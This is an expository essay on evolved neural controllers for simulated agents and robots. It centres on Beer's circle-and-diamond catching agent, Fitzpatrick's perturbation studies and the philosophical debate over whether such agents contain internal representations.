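Some robots had only bumpers and whiskers, so they could not sense anything related to the centre. An early robot of this kind drives in a wide circle and turns sharply away whenever it touches the wall. It circles because one unit excites itself through three loops. Each loop halves the signal, so together they multiply it by 1.5 on every cycle, and the unit's own noise is enough to start the growth. The unit almost certainly reaches full output within about 40 cycles. It then stays there, because even the worst noise leaves 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, which is above the ceiling of 1. At full output, the unit runs one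 wheel at full speed and the other at half speed. Some fifty generations later, the fittest robot takes a wider path because one unit's output wanders between 0.55 and 0.79. A motor changes from half speed to full speed at 0.67, so noise inside the network keeps switching the robot between curving and driving straight. These robots depend on noise, so a noise-free copy of the network would behave differently.

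Other robots also had two simple light sensors, whose position and angle of view evolved along with the network. The walls were black and the floor and ceiling white, so the light reaching the sensors depended on where the robot stood. The evolved robot drove almost straight to the middle and circled there for the rest of the run.

Husbands, Harvey and Cliff analysed sighted robots of this kind in terms of attractors in state space in *Circle in the round* (1995). The analysis is practical because the arena is round and evenly painted, so rotating the robot about the centre would not change its sensor readings. Its distance from the centre and its heading relative to the direction of the centre are therefore enough to describe its situation. A robot that drives steady circles around the centre keeps both numbers constant, so it appears as a single point in a plot of distance against heading.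 If the paths from other starting positions lead to that point, it is an attractor. Noise in the neurons and wheels spreads the point into a small cloud, but the robot still counts as holding its target as long as the noise doesn't carry it out of the basin of attraction.

The axes of this plot are relations between the robot and the arena, so the network has no such attractor without the arena. *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992) had already analysed two of the sighted networks in a similar way, as dynamical systems rather than as devices that transform representations.

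Every run begins next to the wall, so the centre is always about one radius away. A robot could therefore score very well by turning away from the wall, driving a fixed distance and then circling, and that distance would be a kind of stored target. Husbands and colleagues report that visual input controls the motors on the way to the centre, which counts against this explanation. A more direct test would be to start the robot halfway in or enlarge the arena. A robot that drives a fixed distance would then miss the centre, while one with a true attractor there should still end up circling it, provided the visual scene had not changed too much.

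### Two behaviours with one attractor

*Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour* (Buckley, Fine and colleagues, 2008) tests whether an agent that has to behave in two different ways needs two attractors in its network, using a task that seems to call for one attractor per behaviour. A round agent approaches a series of lights using a single light sensor. Every so often the experimenters move the sensor from the front of the body to the back, or the other way round, and the agent receives no signal that it has moved. The body blocks light from the far side and the agent can't drive in reverse, so its old way of steering fails after the change.

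Some memory seems to be needed here. None of 70 attempts with feedforward networks, which have no internal state, got beyond simple light-seeking with the sensor at the front. Ordinary CTRNNs of four neurons succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, and each of the three had two attractors when Buckley and colleagues removed its input. When they cut the input in the middle of a run, the network settled, as expected, to one attractor if the sensor was at the front and to the other if it was at the back.

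Buckley and colleagues also repeated the search with a constraint that favoured networks with a single attractor. Without this second search, one could have said that each attractor stored a strategy. To apply the constraint, they set every bias to zero, which makes the state with all neurons at zero a resting point, and rejected any network in which small disturbances of that state would grow. This doesn't guarantee that there are no other attractors, so they also let the successful networks relax from many random states, without input and with various constant inputs. Two of the 50 attempts succeeded, and both networks always settled to the same state.

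These two agents still moved in a distinct way for each of the two sensor positions. As they moved, their neural activity followed one of two separate bundles of transients in the same basin of attraction. Each way of moving produces a pattern of light at the sensor that keeps the network in the bundle producing that movement. When the sensor changes position, the old behaviour starts to carry the agent away from the light, which changes the input, and the activity drifts to the other bundle.

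Buckley and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this arrangement. A network with two attractors can stay in one of them indefinitely, but a network with only one depends on the environment to keep refreshing the difference. After long enough in the dark, it would lose all trace of where its sensor had been. They therefore suggest that some tasks may be "attractor hungry".

With ten neurons, the constraint made success more likely. Constrained networks succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 28 per cent for unconstrained networks and 44 per cent for networks with zero biases but no stability condition. The unconstrained results most clearly show the difficulty of inferring behaviour from a list of attractors. Of the 14 successful unconstrained networks, 7 used only one attractor during their lifetimes, and only 3 of those 7 had no others. The other 4 had additional attractors,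 found by testing the network in isolation, that the agent never used.

In *Evolving experience-dependent robust behaviour in embodied agents*, Fernandez Leon studied one-legged walkers that could alter the signals from their own bodies, and found that their robustness depended on transients as well as on the controller's attractors. In 2011 he compared agents with one attractor and agents with two on a task in which they had to approach one kind of object and avoid another. The agents with one attractor tended to cope better with disturbances to their sensors and movements, with mutations, and with changes to the structure of the network. This is modest evidence against the idea that a behaviour needs its own attractor in the network to be robust, because the tendency was found in one task and could have causes other than the number of attractors. *Behavioral robustness and the distributed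 mechanisms hypothesis*, an overview of four such experiments, reports that neural control was not sufficient for robust behaviour in any of them.

The number of attractors in an isolated network is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do. The one-neuron leg produces a single behaviour, although its isolated neuron has two attractors. Buckley and colleagues' constrained agents produce two behaviours with a network that has only one attractor in isolation.

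### Reaching a place without seeing it

All the agents so far stay in contact with whatever they are pursuing. In *Doing Without Representations Which Specify What To Do*, Keijzer (1998) is sympathetic to explaining behaviour by the interaction of organism and environment, but he thinks the success of such models depends on this contact, because the environment has to provide enough context for the right behaviour. He sees anticipatory behaviour as the real challenge, because it is organized over longer stretches of time than the immediate surroundings can account for.

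Alongside their walkers, Gallagher and Beer built agents that had motors setting their speed directly instead of a leg. They switched off all the proximity sensors permanently as soon as the agent began to move, so it could sense the falling object only from its starting position and then had to travel to the right spot without sensor input. Two of three attempts produced agents that did this fairly well, typically missing by about 12 and 15 units on random trials.

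Here the disconnection is part of the task, and the agent still gets to roughly the right place. Something inside it must persist from when it could see the object, much as the stored r brings an agent to its target in the dark. Gallagher and Beer did not identify what persists. They ask whether the location is present in the activity of one neuron or a group, how it would be updated as the agent moves, and what could explain the behaviour if it isn't there.

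## The agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

In 1996 Beer designed a task in which an agent has to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent can't treat all objects alike, as it could if it only had to get underneath them. In 2003 he published a long analysis of one evolved agent, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. He found no part of the network that registers the shape and no other part that sets the destination to match, although the task seems to call for both.

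Beer calls behaviour of this sort minimally cognitive, meaning the simplest behaviour that raises questions about perception, memory or representation. In *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, Beer (2002) names the lack of a proper theoretical framework as one obstacle to bringing embodiment and dynamics into cognitive science, and the agent was meant to help with that. Fitzpatrick points out that the agent has many features that matter in biology but no immediate counterpart in nature. It can therefore show what a small network can do, but not how any real creature tells shapes apart.

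### The task and the network

The arena is 400 units wide and 275 high. The agent has a round body 30 units across and can move only sideways along the bottom. Objects fall straight down from the top, one at a time. Each is either a circle 30 units across or a diamond, a square with 30-unit sides standing on one corner. The diamond is about 42 units wide, so as long as the sizes stay fixed, an agent could in principle tell the two apart by width alone, without responding to corners or curves.

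The agent senses objects with seven rays that fan out upwards over 30 degrees, 5 degrees apart. When a ray hits an object, its sensory neuron receives an input that is stronger the closer the object is. When an object is directly overhead, with its centre 100 units above the agent's, a circle touches the three middle rays and a diamond touches five. A circle as wide as the diamond would also touch five, but at different distances, because a circle's underside is flatter. The rays next to the central one would meet the wide circle about 80 units from the agent's centre and the diamond at about 87. To find out which cue an evolved agent relies on, an experimenter would have to present circles and diamonds of equal width.

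The network is a CTRNN of 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, send signals to five interneurons, which also send signals to one another and to themselves. The interneurons drive two motor neurons that push in opposite directions. If s is the state of a neuron, x the agent's horizontal distance from the object's line of fall, and y the object's height, the body and the object obey

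dx/dt = 5[σ(s₁₃ + θ₁₃) − σ(s₁₄ + θ₁₄)] and dy/dt = −3.

Each σ lies between 0 and 1, so the agent's top speed is 5, somewhat faster than the object falls. The object takes about 92 units of time to fall the full height of the arena.

Beer required the network to be symmetrical, so every connection on the left has the same weight as its mirror image on the right. The 70 connections therefore need only 36 separate weights. Including the biases, the time constants and a gain for the sensors, the genetic algorithm has to find 47 numbers.

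If an object falls exactly overhead and the two halves of the network start in matching states, symmetry makes the motors always cancel, and the agent stays where it is whatever the object's shape. Sitting still under a diamond is therefore always one solution of the equations. The agent can avoid diamonds only if that solution is unstable, so that a slight offset to one side grows. Under a circle, an offset has to shrink by the end of the fall. Turning the light-seeker's approach into flight required reversing the sign of k, whereas here the object's shape has to make an equivalent difference while the wiring stays the same.

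The score depends only on the horizontal distance between the agent and the object when the object reaches the agent's level. Agents score higher for being closer to circles and farther from diamonds, though moving beyond a certain distance from a diamond doesn't raise the score further. The score doesn't reward looking at the object or responding early. The best agent evolved under this score handles nearly all objects correctly.

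### Scanning, and when the outcome becomes fixed

The agent begins the same way with both shapes. It moves until the object is roughly overhead, then scans it by shifting from side to side several times as the object falls. After scanning, it settles under a circle or moves off to one side of a diamond. Someone who watched only the start of a diamond trial would conclude that the agent was trying to catch the diamond.

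Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, stresses that this active scanning was an unexpected result of evolution and is hard to infer from the equations. It therefore needs its own explanation. By scanning, the agent also partly determines its own sensory input, since each sideways movement changes which rays hit the object and at what distance.

In one set of trials, Beer tested the agent with a series of shapes partway between a circle and a diamond. It mostly caught the shapes near the circle end and mostly avoided those near the diamond end, with a fairly abrupt change in between. Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception. An internal category with a sharp boundary could explain it, but so could a system whose paths diverge, because such a system also turns a small difference in shape into a large difference in final position.

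Beer also swapped the object for the other shape in mid-fall. The agent responds to the new shape if the swap comes early, and to the old one if it comes late enough. By varying the moment of the swap, Beer estimated that the outcome becomes irreversible late, close to the moment of action. He took this to be when the agent makes its decision. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, found the criterion odd, since people often make a firm decision and then change it, even without new information.

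A late swap might also fail simply because the agent can't get out of the way in time. An agent directly beneath a diamond has to move about 36 units to be clear of it, which takes about 7 units of time at top speed. The object falls about 22 units in that time. If the agent becomes committed while the object is still well over 22 units above it, the commitment must come from the state of the network and its coupling to the object, and not just from the body's speed limit.

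### The whole coupled system

Beer analysed the agent at three levels, starting with the coupled system of network, body and environment. This system has sixteen state variables: the states of the fourteen neurons, x and y. The object's shape is a parameter that affects how the sensory input depends on x and y. Swapping the shape in mid-fall changes this parameter but none of the sixteen variables, so the system continues from the same state under different dynamics.

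The object never stops falling, so the system has no resting point during a trial. Catching a circle is therefore a transient and not an attractor in the strict sense, unlike the light-seeker's arrival at the lamp. Paths from many starting positions converge on x = 0 by the time a circle arrives, and end up well to either side if the object is a diamond. The behaviour is still equifinal, but the paths only have to meet when the object arrives.

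Nobody can picture a path through sixteen dimensions, so Beer drew three-dimensional projections. Clark singles out one that combines the object's height, the agent's horizontal position relative to it, and the output of interneuron 9. These axes come from the environment, the body and the network respectively. Such a plot can show paths for circles and diamonds starting close together and later separating, but not what separates them.

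The agent can also lose sight of the object before the trial ends. The fan of rays is narrow near the agent, so by the time the object's centre is 50 units above the agent's, an agent more than about 35 units to the side of a diamond can no longer sense it. All seven inputs are then zero, as they would be for a circle that had passed out of view. For the remaining 17 or so units of time, the agent will stay clear of the diamond as long as its own dynamics don't carry it back. Standing still is enough, so the agent needs no record that the object was a diamond.

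### How the agent and the object affect each other

To explain why the paths separate, Beer separated how the object's relative position affects the agent's movement from how that movement changes the relative position. He worked out what the network would do if the object stayed at a fixed position relative to the agent. The sensory input would then be constant, the network would settle, and the agent would move at a steady horizontal velocity. Repeating this for every combination of x and y gives a map called a steady-state velocity field, with one map for circles and another for diamonds. In some regions of a map the agent moves towards the object, and in others it moves away. In some, it can settle into moving in either direction, depending on the network's state when the agent enters the region.

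The map again uses the quasistatic approximation, with the object's position in place of a fixed input, so it gives the velocity the network is heading toward rather than the agent's current velocity.

Beer therefore drew the agent's actual paths on top of the maps. When a path enters a region that pushes against the current direction of movement, the agent turns round if the path stays there long enough for the velocity to approach the region's steady value. Beer calls this a reversal. If the path leaves too soon, the agent continues in the same direction, which he calls an overshoot. Scanning is a series of overshoots and reversals.

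A simplified version shows what decides between them. Suppose the agent's velocity v approaches the steady value V of the region it is in with a lag T:

dv/dt = (V − v)/T.

An agent moving at a speed of 4 enters a region where the steady velocity is 4 in the opposite direction. Its velocity then follows v = −4 + 8 exp(−t/T), where T is the lag, and reaches zero after about 0.69T, when the agent has travelled about 1.23T into the region. With a lag of 5, the agent turns round if the region is more than about 6 units wide. If the region is narrower, the agent comes out on the other side, slower but still moving the same way. Turning round takes about 3.5 units of time, in which the object falls about 10 units, so the region must also extend far enough downwards.

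A longer lag therefore makes overshoots more common. (Zednik writes in a footnote that a high time constant makes the velocity adjust quickly, but in his printed equations it makes the neurons slower.) An agent with the same wiring but faster neurons would follow the map more closely, and might not scan the same way or sort the shapes correctly.

At each moment, the network pushes the agent's velocity towards the steady velocity for the current view, starting from the velocity that earlier views produced. The resulting movement produces the next view. Circles and diamonds have different maps, so the agent reverses at different points for each shape, and these differences add up during the scan. The reversals keep bringing the agent back to a circle until it settles underneath, but with a diamond they eventually leave it in a region where it moves away.

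If this account is right, altering the maps should alter the behaviour in predictable ways, and it does. Shrinking the central region makes the agent avoid more objects, including ones it should catch. Enlarging it, at the expense of the surrounding regions that push the agent away, makes the agent catch more. Zednik adds a prediction that Beer does not mention, that a faster agent would overshoot more regions and so catch and avoid different objects. The maps therefore do more than redescribe the agent's observed paths.

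### What the neurons contribute

To explain why the network has these velocity fields, Beer drew a separate field for each interneuron, showing how much that neuron adds to the agent's steady velocity for each position of the object. The sum of the fields of interneurons 8, 9, 11 and 12 closely resembles the field of the whole agent on circle trials. The match is only approximate because the motor neurons respond to their inputs along an S-shaped curve, so the agent's velocity isn't a simple sum of what the interneurons send.

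Interneuron 10 is missing from this list because Beer found that it plays no significant role. The symmetry of the network helps to explain why. Interneuron j affects the difference between the two motor inputs in proportion to

(wⱼ,₁₃ − wⱼ,₁₄) σ(sⱼ + θⱼ).

Interneuron 10 is in the middle and is its own mirror image, so its two weights are equal and this difference is zero. Symmetry alone doesn't prove that it has no effect, because it could still have influenced the other interneurons or made both motors more or less responsive.

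Each of the four useful interneurons adds a push whose direction and strength depend on where the object is. The agent's response comes from the combination of these pushes, and no single interneuron detects circles. Even a complete account of the neurons would explain only the velocity field. Zednik emphasizes that the agent's field can be built from the fields of its interneurons, but that explaining the scanning also requires the agent's paths, which depend on how movement changes its view.

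### In what sense the network does not know

Beer concludes that the evolved network by itself "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". On his account, the distinction arises only over time, when the network is in its particular body and the environment where it evolved.

This conclusion needs some qualification. The maps for circles and diamonds differ, so at some positions a motionless circle and a motionless diamond would make the same network settle to different velocities. In a weak sense, then, the network does discriminate between them without relying on movement. But the motor output at one instant usually doesn't reveal which shape is falling, because the network steers towards circles from some positions and away from them at others, and the same is true of diamonds. The two shapes lead reliably to different results only over the course of the scan.

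The interneurons may well carry information about shape at some point in the fall, since by the end of a trial the agent behaves differently with circles and diamonds, and the neurons control its movement. Even if a probe could decode the shape from them late in the fall, that would not refute Beer, because the correlation might result from the agent having already moved away.

Beer's remark is about the difference between the shapes, and it leaves open how to describe the agent's goals. In catching, the agent's destination is directly beneath the object because the two halves of the network balance there, much as the light-seeker's two readings balance at the lamp. In avoiding, any place far enough to the left or right scores equally well, so it is hard to see what a stored target would contain. The scoring program sets a limit beyond which extra distance earns nothing, but nothing in Beer's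 analysis suggests that the network also contains this limit.

### A mechanism that extends beyond the network

Zednik uses Beer's agent as a counterexample to the contrast many philosophers draw between dynamical and mechanistic explanations. On their view, a dynamical model works like a law of nature, from which one can derive what a system will do without learning what its parts contribute. Beer, however, identifies two working parts, the embodied network and the environment, and describes what each does and how their operations fit together in time. According to Zednik, this describes a mechanism in the language of differential equations.

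Part of this mechanism lies outside the agent. Zednik defends this claim by citing the philosopher Carl Craver, who holds that a mechanism's boundaries depend on the phenomenon being explained and include whatever is relevant to it. On this view, the mechanism that converts sensory input into motor output is inside the agent, but the mechanism that sorts shapes by scanning also includes the falling object and its changing position. Bechtel, who had earlier argued that the governor's arm angle is a representation, disagrees. He accepts that the environment supplies conditions that a mental mechanism needs, but he places the mechanism itself in the mind or brain.

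Both sides of this disagreement can accept the same equations and velocity fields for Beer's agent. Zednik's reading has a practical advantage, though, because it helps researchers decide where to look. A researcher who recorded only from the network to find out why the agent leaves a diamond would miss one of the two operations that produce the behaviour.

The example also bears on van Gelder's claim about the governor. Van Gelder, Wheeler and others argued that when two things continuously affect each other, it is hard to say what each contributes, and so hard to explain the whole by its parts. Beer's network and its surroundings affect each other in this way, yet he works out what each contributes by asking what the network would do if its input stopped changing. Zednik concludes that dynamical explanation is less opposed to reduction than many of its early supporters believed, but he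 admits that it is unclear how far Beer's methods will extend to larger and more realistic systems. Beer's system has only two components, and the environment's state has just two dimensions, so a single picture can show it.

### An agent that knows it is making a mistake

*Adaptive Behavior* printed the analysis with nine commentaries and a second article, on search behaviour in a simple nonlinear system. dblp's *Adaptive Behaviour, Volume 11* lists the commentaries and the replies. Most of the objections are about what the agent leaves out rather than errors in the analysis. Clark calls the paper a tour de force of detailed modelling and asks readers to imagine a child playing the same game on a screen. The child sometimes makes a move and knows straight away that it is wrong, but can't stop it in time. His other example is a person who reads a sign saying not to flush a faulty toilet,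 understands it, and flushes anyway.

In such cases the person's action conflicts with what the person knows. Clark suggests that this could be explained by saying that one of the processes leading to action involves a representation of the goal, such as moving towards the circle, but a different process determined the action on this occasion. Beer's agent has no such separation between knowledge and action because the same few neurons serve for both judgment and action, so its movement is the only evidence of what it "judges".

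When Beer's agent catches a diamond, an observer can call this a mistake because the scoring program penalizes it. But the agent itself contains no standard that its movement could fail to meet. A stored setpoint with a comparator would provide at least a minimal standard, since the comparator would keep registering an error even if someone disconnected the motors. Such an error signal is still far from a child's awareness of having gone wrong, but it shows why, in Clark's cases, it seems attractive to posit a goal separate from the action.

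Clark accepts that a goal can be stored outside the brain, since a person can keep track of a target number on their fingers or on paper and still drift away from it. But he objects that Beer's method treats neural, bodily and environmental variables as interchangeable, and so may hide the difference between things that affect action directly and things that affect it by changing what the agent thinks or remembers. He suspects that in a system that really knows circles from diamonds, researchers would find internal states that code for the shape. The same gap between judgment and behaviour would also allow misrepresentation, since an agent could be wrong about the world and still behave successfully, or fail even though it had judged correctly.

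The objection limits how far Beer's result generalizes. It doesn't undermine his account of his own agent, and Clark doesn't say that it does. An agent can sort objects into two classes and act differently towards them without a separate representation of its goal, but it doesn't follow that an agent without one could also notice, while acting, that it was failing at what it set out to do.

### Whether the method could find a representation

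Bullock (2003), in *Making Room for Representation*, asks whether Beer would have found representations if they had been there. Dynamical analysis may be neutral, able to reveal representations in some systems and their absence in others. Or it may describe every system at a level where representations never appear, as a description of colliding atoms would. In that case, even a dynamical account of an old-fashioned symbolic AI program would contain no representations, and their absence from Beer's account would not be evidence that his agent lacks them.

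The agent with the stored r gives a partial answer. Its equation is as dynamical as the light-seeker's, yet simple interventions were enough to distinguish the two. Dynamical analysis can therefore detect a goal representation when it is a single number that an experimenter knows how to change. It is less clear whether the analysis would detect the same information if it were spread over five interneurons and changed from moment to moment. The natural control would be to apply Beer's analysis to an agent of similar size known to contain a representation.

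Zednik discusses a dynamical model that comes closer to providing one. Thelen and colleagues model the A-not-B error, in which an infant who has repeatedly reached for a toy at place A keeps reaching there after seeing an adult hide it at place B. Each place has an activation level, and the infant reaches for a place when its activation passes a threshold. The input to these levels is the sum of three terms, one for the fixed layout of the task, one for the cue on the present trial, and one for the memory of earlier reaches. The memory term persists after the reaches that produced it, so dynamical models can include stored information as a separate component, whether or not one calls it a representation. But Thelen and colleagues built this component into their model, and Bullock wants to know whether an analyst could discover one in a system that nobody had designed.

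Bullock also questions what Beer was looking for. Beer describes representations as internal states that correspond in a fairly straightforward way to the objects and relations in an observer's description of the agent and its surroundings. But the states might correspond to something the network uses that no observer has thought to name, or the correspondence might be complicated. A search for a circle detector would miss both possibilities. In this agent, for example, some combination of interneurons might track how quickly the rays lose the object as the agent moves, which would help in telling the shapes apart.

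Bullock thinks Beer should use his method to sort out the many competing notions of representation instead of treating their number as a sign that the idea is failing. He also wants an explanation of why the behaviour looks meaningful to us, and "why it is cognition rather than just motion".

### Knowledge without a location

de Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, criticize Beer from the other side. They accept that he has no need of internal representations, but think that he gives up too much along with them. In their reading, he assumes that words like "knowledge" and "meaning" must either refer to representational machinery inside the agent or drop out of the science in favour of equations. They propose a third option, on which knowledge is a feature of the coupled system, just as perception and action are. The agent can then know circles from diamonds even though its network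 doesn't.

They support this by noting that Beer himself has to describe his agent as catching circles and avoiding diamonds. Someone given only the sixteen equations and the parameter values would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to see what the activity was for. The description also matches what evolution selected the agent to do.

This is a convincing argument for keeping both kinds of description, and it is compatible with the analysis of the velocity fields. It also gives a reasonable sense to saying that the agent has a goal, namely that the coupled system reliably ends up in one sort of state and the agent's ancestors reproduced because theirs did. But it makes the word "know" less informative. If every coupled system that reliably sorts things knows the difference between them, then a coin-sorting machine in a shop knows pennies from pounds. De Pinedo and Noble are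 right that nobody needs to find the knowledge in the machine's parts. But if knowing the difference just consists in acting on it, it becomes harder to ask Clark's question of whether the agent could know the difference and still act wrongly.

Other commentators stated their conclusions in their titles. Shimon Edelman called his commentary *But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations*, and Keijzer, who had earlier raised the case of anticipatory behaviour, called his *Making Decisions does not Suffice for Minimal Cognition*.

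Beer had addressed some of these objections in the article. He noted that people call many things representations, from internal states that merely correlate with the world to full symbolic languages of thought, and he suspected that such a flexible notion explains little. He also rejected the idea of rescuing the notion by letting representations extend into the environment. De Pinedo and Noble agree with him on this point, since circles in the world can't sensibly represent themselves.

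Beer called his formal reply *Arches and Stones in Cognitive Architecture*. An arch stands because its stones press against one another, so it makes little sense to ask which stone holds it up, although it would fall without them. The image seems to fit his analysis of the agent, in which each interneuron has some influence but no single one produces the category. It doesn't settle Clark's question, because some structures do have a part with a special role, and one has to examine a structure to find out whether it has such a part. Zednik mentions a 2009 study by Ward and Ward that examined Beer's agent for representations, and he thinks Beer's description of the agent's mechanism made such a search possible.

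## Looking for internal representations in catching agents

Beer ended his 1996 paper on the circle-catching task by asking whether such agents contain circle and diamond detectors, and whether they use representations in any meaningful sense. Fitzpatrick took up these questions by evolving his own agent with the same kind of network, body and falling objects. Other researchers later searched for representations in agents that sort falling blocks by size. Some found them and others did not, and much of the difference depends on whether the agents needed any.

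### Width, read from the timing of two sensors

Fitzpatrick's agent became competent after several thousand generations. Like Beer's, it approached every object at first and then either stayed underneath or moved away. The circle was 30 units wide and the diamond 42.4, so the agent could have told them apart by width, and Fitzpatrick therefore presented both shapes at other widths. The agent avoided a circle 42.4 units wide and caught a diamond 30 units wide. It responded almost identically to the two shapes whenever their widths matched, catching objects between about 20 and 30 units wide and avoiding wider and narrower ones, whereas Beer had speculated that agents would tell smooth objects from pointed ones.

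Every agent Fitzpatrick evolved on the original task used width in some way. Beer's agents may have used a different cue, since evolution doesn't find the same solution each time, but Fitzpatrick's finding shows how easily a search for representations can go wrong. If a researcher presented only the two original objects to an agent like Fitzpatrick's and found a neuron active for diamonds, they would probably call it a diamond detector, even though a wide circle would very likely activate it too.

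Fitzpatrick also tested which sensors pick up the width. Blinding a sensor interferes with approaching and catching as well as with telling the objects apart, so he instead gave one sensor the reading it would have had from the other shape, while the other six responded to the real object. This is possible only in simulation. Only two of the seven sensors had much effect. When the object started to the agent's right, these were the rightmost sensor and the one just to the left of centre.

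As the agent moves past the object, each of these sensors is active for a while. With a diamond the two active periods overlap, and with a circle there is a gap between them. When Fitzpatrick varied the gap artificially, the agent's response ranged from approach to flight. Reducing the sensors to an on-off signal, with no information about distance, made the agent slightly less efficient at catching but did not otherwise change its behaviour.

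An agent can respond to an overlap without any memory, because both signals are present at once. To respond to the length of a gap, it needs something that persists after the first signal ends until the second arrives. In a CTRNN, the slow decay of a neuron's state could be enough. That would be a very modest form of memory, and other sensors may still detect the object during the gap.

### Two neurons that can tip the outcome

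The activity of all five interneurons correlated with the object's width, as expected, since each receives signals from all seven sensors and the other interneurons. The large differences between circle and diamond trials appeared only late, because by then the agent was already close to the object or far from it. A probe like those researchers train on large networks could probably have read the width from any of the five, but this would have shown little about how the agent uses it.

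Fitzpatrick therefore disturbed the neurons instead of just recording them. In each diamond trial, he gave one interneuron a small "kick", a sudden change in its state, varying the neuron and the moment across trials. Kicks to three of the neurons made little difference at any time. A kick to neuron 2 or neuron 5 could make the agent catch the diamond, but only if it came between about 50 and 100 steps into a trial of roughly 300. Swapping the object's shape changed the response during much the same period. When the object fell on the agent's left, the sensitive neurons were 4 and 1, the mirror images of 2 and 5.

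He considered saying that the two neurons represent the object during this period, because their state correlates with something outside the agent and clearly affects its behaviour. He decided instead to "call a bifurcation a bifurcation". The supposed representation is brief, and the same neurons mean something different earlier and later, if they mean anything at all. It also moves to other neurons when the object is on the other side. A representation also needs a user, and he could not satisfactorily identify one.

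The word "bifurcation" is a little loose here, because a kick changes the system's state, not a parameter. Fitzpatrick found something closer to a boundary between basins of attraction, although strictly the agent is on a transient throughout the fall. The single neuron described earlier, for example, has attractors near 0.4 and 5.6 and a boundary at 3. A kick of 0.3 when its state is 2.8 will send it to the upper attractor, but the same kick at 0.4 has no lasting effect.

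His reasons for rejecting representation are not equally good. A computer's memory register also holds different contents from one moment to the next, and nobody concludes that it never represents anything. The change of neurons is an even weaker reason, because the network is symmetrical and a mirror-image object must therefore involve mirror-image neurons. The pair is always the outermost neuron on the object's side and the inner neuron on the other. The difficulty of identifying a user is more serious. Bechtel could point to the valve as the user of the governor's arm angle, but each of these five interneurons sends signals to all the others and to itself, so the user and the thing used are hard to separate. The motor neurons could still qualify as users, since they receive signals from the interneurons and send none back.

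The kicks show that the outcome is sensitive to neurons 2 and 5 at that time, but not that information about width normally reaches the motors through them. A better test would be to record the two neurons in a circle trial and write their values into a diamond trial at the same moment. If the agent then caught the diamond, and copying the values of the other three neurons had no effect, the pair would be carrying the information about width. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) perform this kind of operation, which they call an "interchange intervention", on trained networks in *The price of knowing how a network computes*.

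Fitzpatrick concludes that an agent can do the task without anything identifiable as a representation in the conventional sense. The evidence shows only that he looked for a stable one and didn't find it. He also failed to find one spread across the whole network, using several methods that compress many variables into a few. But another of his agents had a neuron that was high for diamonds and low for circles, so even on this task, some agents may have a representation and others not. And if neurons 2 and 5 do carry the width, that is a property of the object, and whether the agent should approach or flee would still depend on how the rest of the system responds to those neurons.

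### Tasks that call for a stand-in

A search that finds no representation is informative only if the agent had some use for one. In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio introduced the term "representation-hungry" for two kinds of problem that seem to require internal stand-ins. In the first, the agent must deal with things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as a meal it might cook tomorrow. In the second, it must respond to a property whose physical signs have little in common, such as being valuable. Following a visible light fits neither kind, and apparently neither does telling circles from diamonds when one is wider than the other, because the width shows up directly in the timing of two sensors.

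Marco Mirolli made this point experimentally in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* (2012). He used Beer's strategy of building minimally cognitive agents and then checking whether their internal states were representations. For this, he defined representing as "standing in" for something, which is close to the stricter definition used for the light-seeker and the agent with a stored r. He found no representation in his first categorization task, but he also found that agents with no internal states at all could perform well on it. He then made a simple change that made the task harder to do without representations. In the agents that evolved to do the modified task, the internal states did stand in for something, so they counted as representations.

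The agents without internal states show that the first task could be done without a stand-in, so it would be a mistake to treat the missing representation as a discovery about embodied agents in general. The modified task is just as useful, because it partly answers Bullock's worry that a dynamical approach might never find representations even where they exist. Mirolli found none in the first task and some in the modified one, so his criterion can at least give either result. He concludes that the dynamical approach would benefit from accepting the notion of representation.

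### How far an agent without memory can go

An agent is reactive if its current sensor readings alone determine what it does. It faces perceptual ambiguity when the same reading calls for different actions on different occasions. In *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005) found that reactive agents can often cope with this ambiguity by using the environment as an external memory.

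In a made-up example, an agent with one sensor stands under the leftmost column of a motionless block. The sensor detects only whether something is overhead. The agent's only rule is to jump three columns to the right if the sensor is on and stay put if it is off. If the block covers columns 1 and 2, the agent jumps once, to column 4, and stops 2.5 columns from the block's centre. If the block covers columns 1 to 4, the sensor is still on at column 4, so the agent jumps again, to column 7, and stops 4.5 columns from the centre. Both readings occur with both blocks, so neither reading identifies the block's size. The agent nevertheless ends up nearer to the small block, and its position is the only trace of what it sensed.

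This example works only from one starting position. In *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks*, de Croon, van Dartel and Postma measured how well the strategy can work in general. In their version of the task, an agent has to catch blocks two columns wide and avoid blocks four columns wide in a world of 20 columns and 10 rows. The blocks fall one row and drift two columns sideways at each step. The agent has four sensors side by side and a table that lists one move for each possible sensor reading. A move can be up to ten columns in either direction. There are 80 different trials, and guessing would get 50 per cent of them right.

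About 90 per cent of the possible block positions produce a reading that is compatible with both sizes. The best table still sorted 71 of 80 blocks correctly (88.75 per cent). De Croon and colleagues then blinded some of the sensors. With only two neighbouring sensors working, every reading was ambiguous, yet the best table was right in 72.5 per cent of trials. With one sensor, the best result was about 61 per cent. In both cases no reading contained information about the size of the block, so any sorting the agents did must have come from how their own movements and the block's movement interacted over time.

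De Croon and colleagues also examined one arrangement exhaustively. Two separated sensors give four possible readings, and with 21 possible moves for each there are 194,481 tables. The best of these scored 77.5 per cent. They then calculated the average score of all the tables that contain a given entry, such as "move two columns right when neither sensor is on". These averages all lay between 43 and 53 per cent, and a table built from the entries with the highest averages scored only 51.25 per cent. Even in a controller with just four visible entries, success depended on how the entries were combined. This matters for anyone who hopes to find the responsible part of a larger network by rating the parts one at a time.

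Memory helps, but less than one might expect. In *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour*, van Dartel, Postma and van den Herik cut off the sensor input for the last few steps of each trial, so the robots had to finish the task blind. They compared two feedforward controllers, in which signals pass only from input to output, with a recurrent one. Feeding some of the output back into the input, which gives a feedforward controller a form of memory, slightly improved the results for most lengths of blindness. It gave the recurrent controller no general advantage, presumably because that controller could already store information. With no input for the whole trial, every robot performed at chance.

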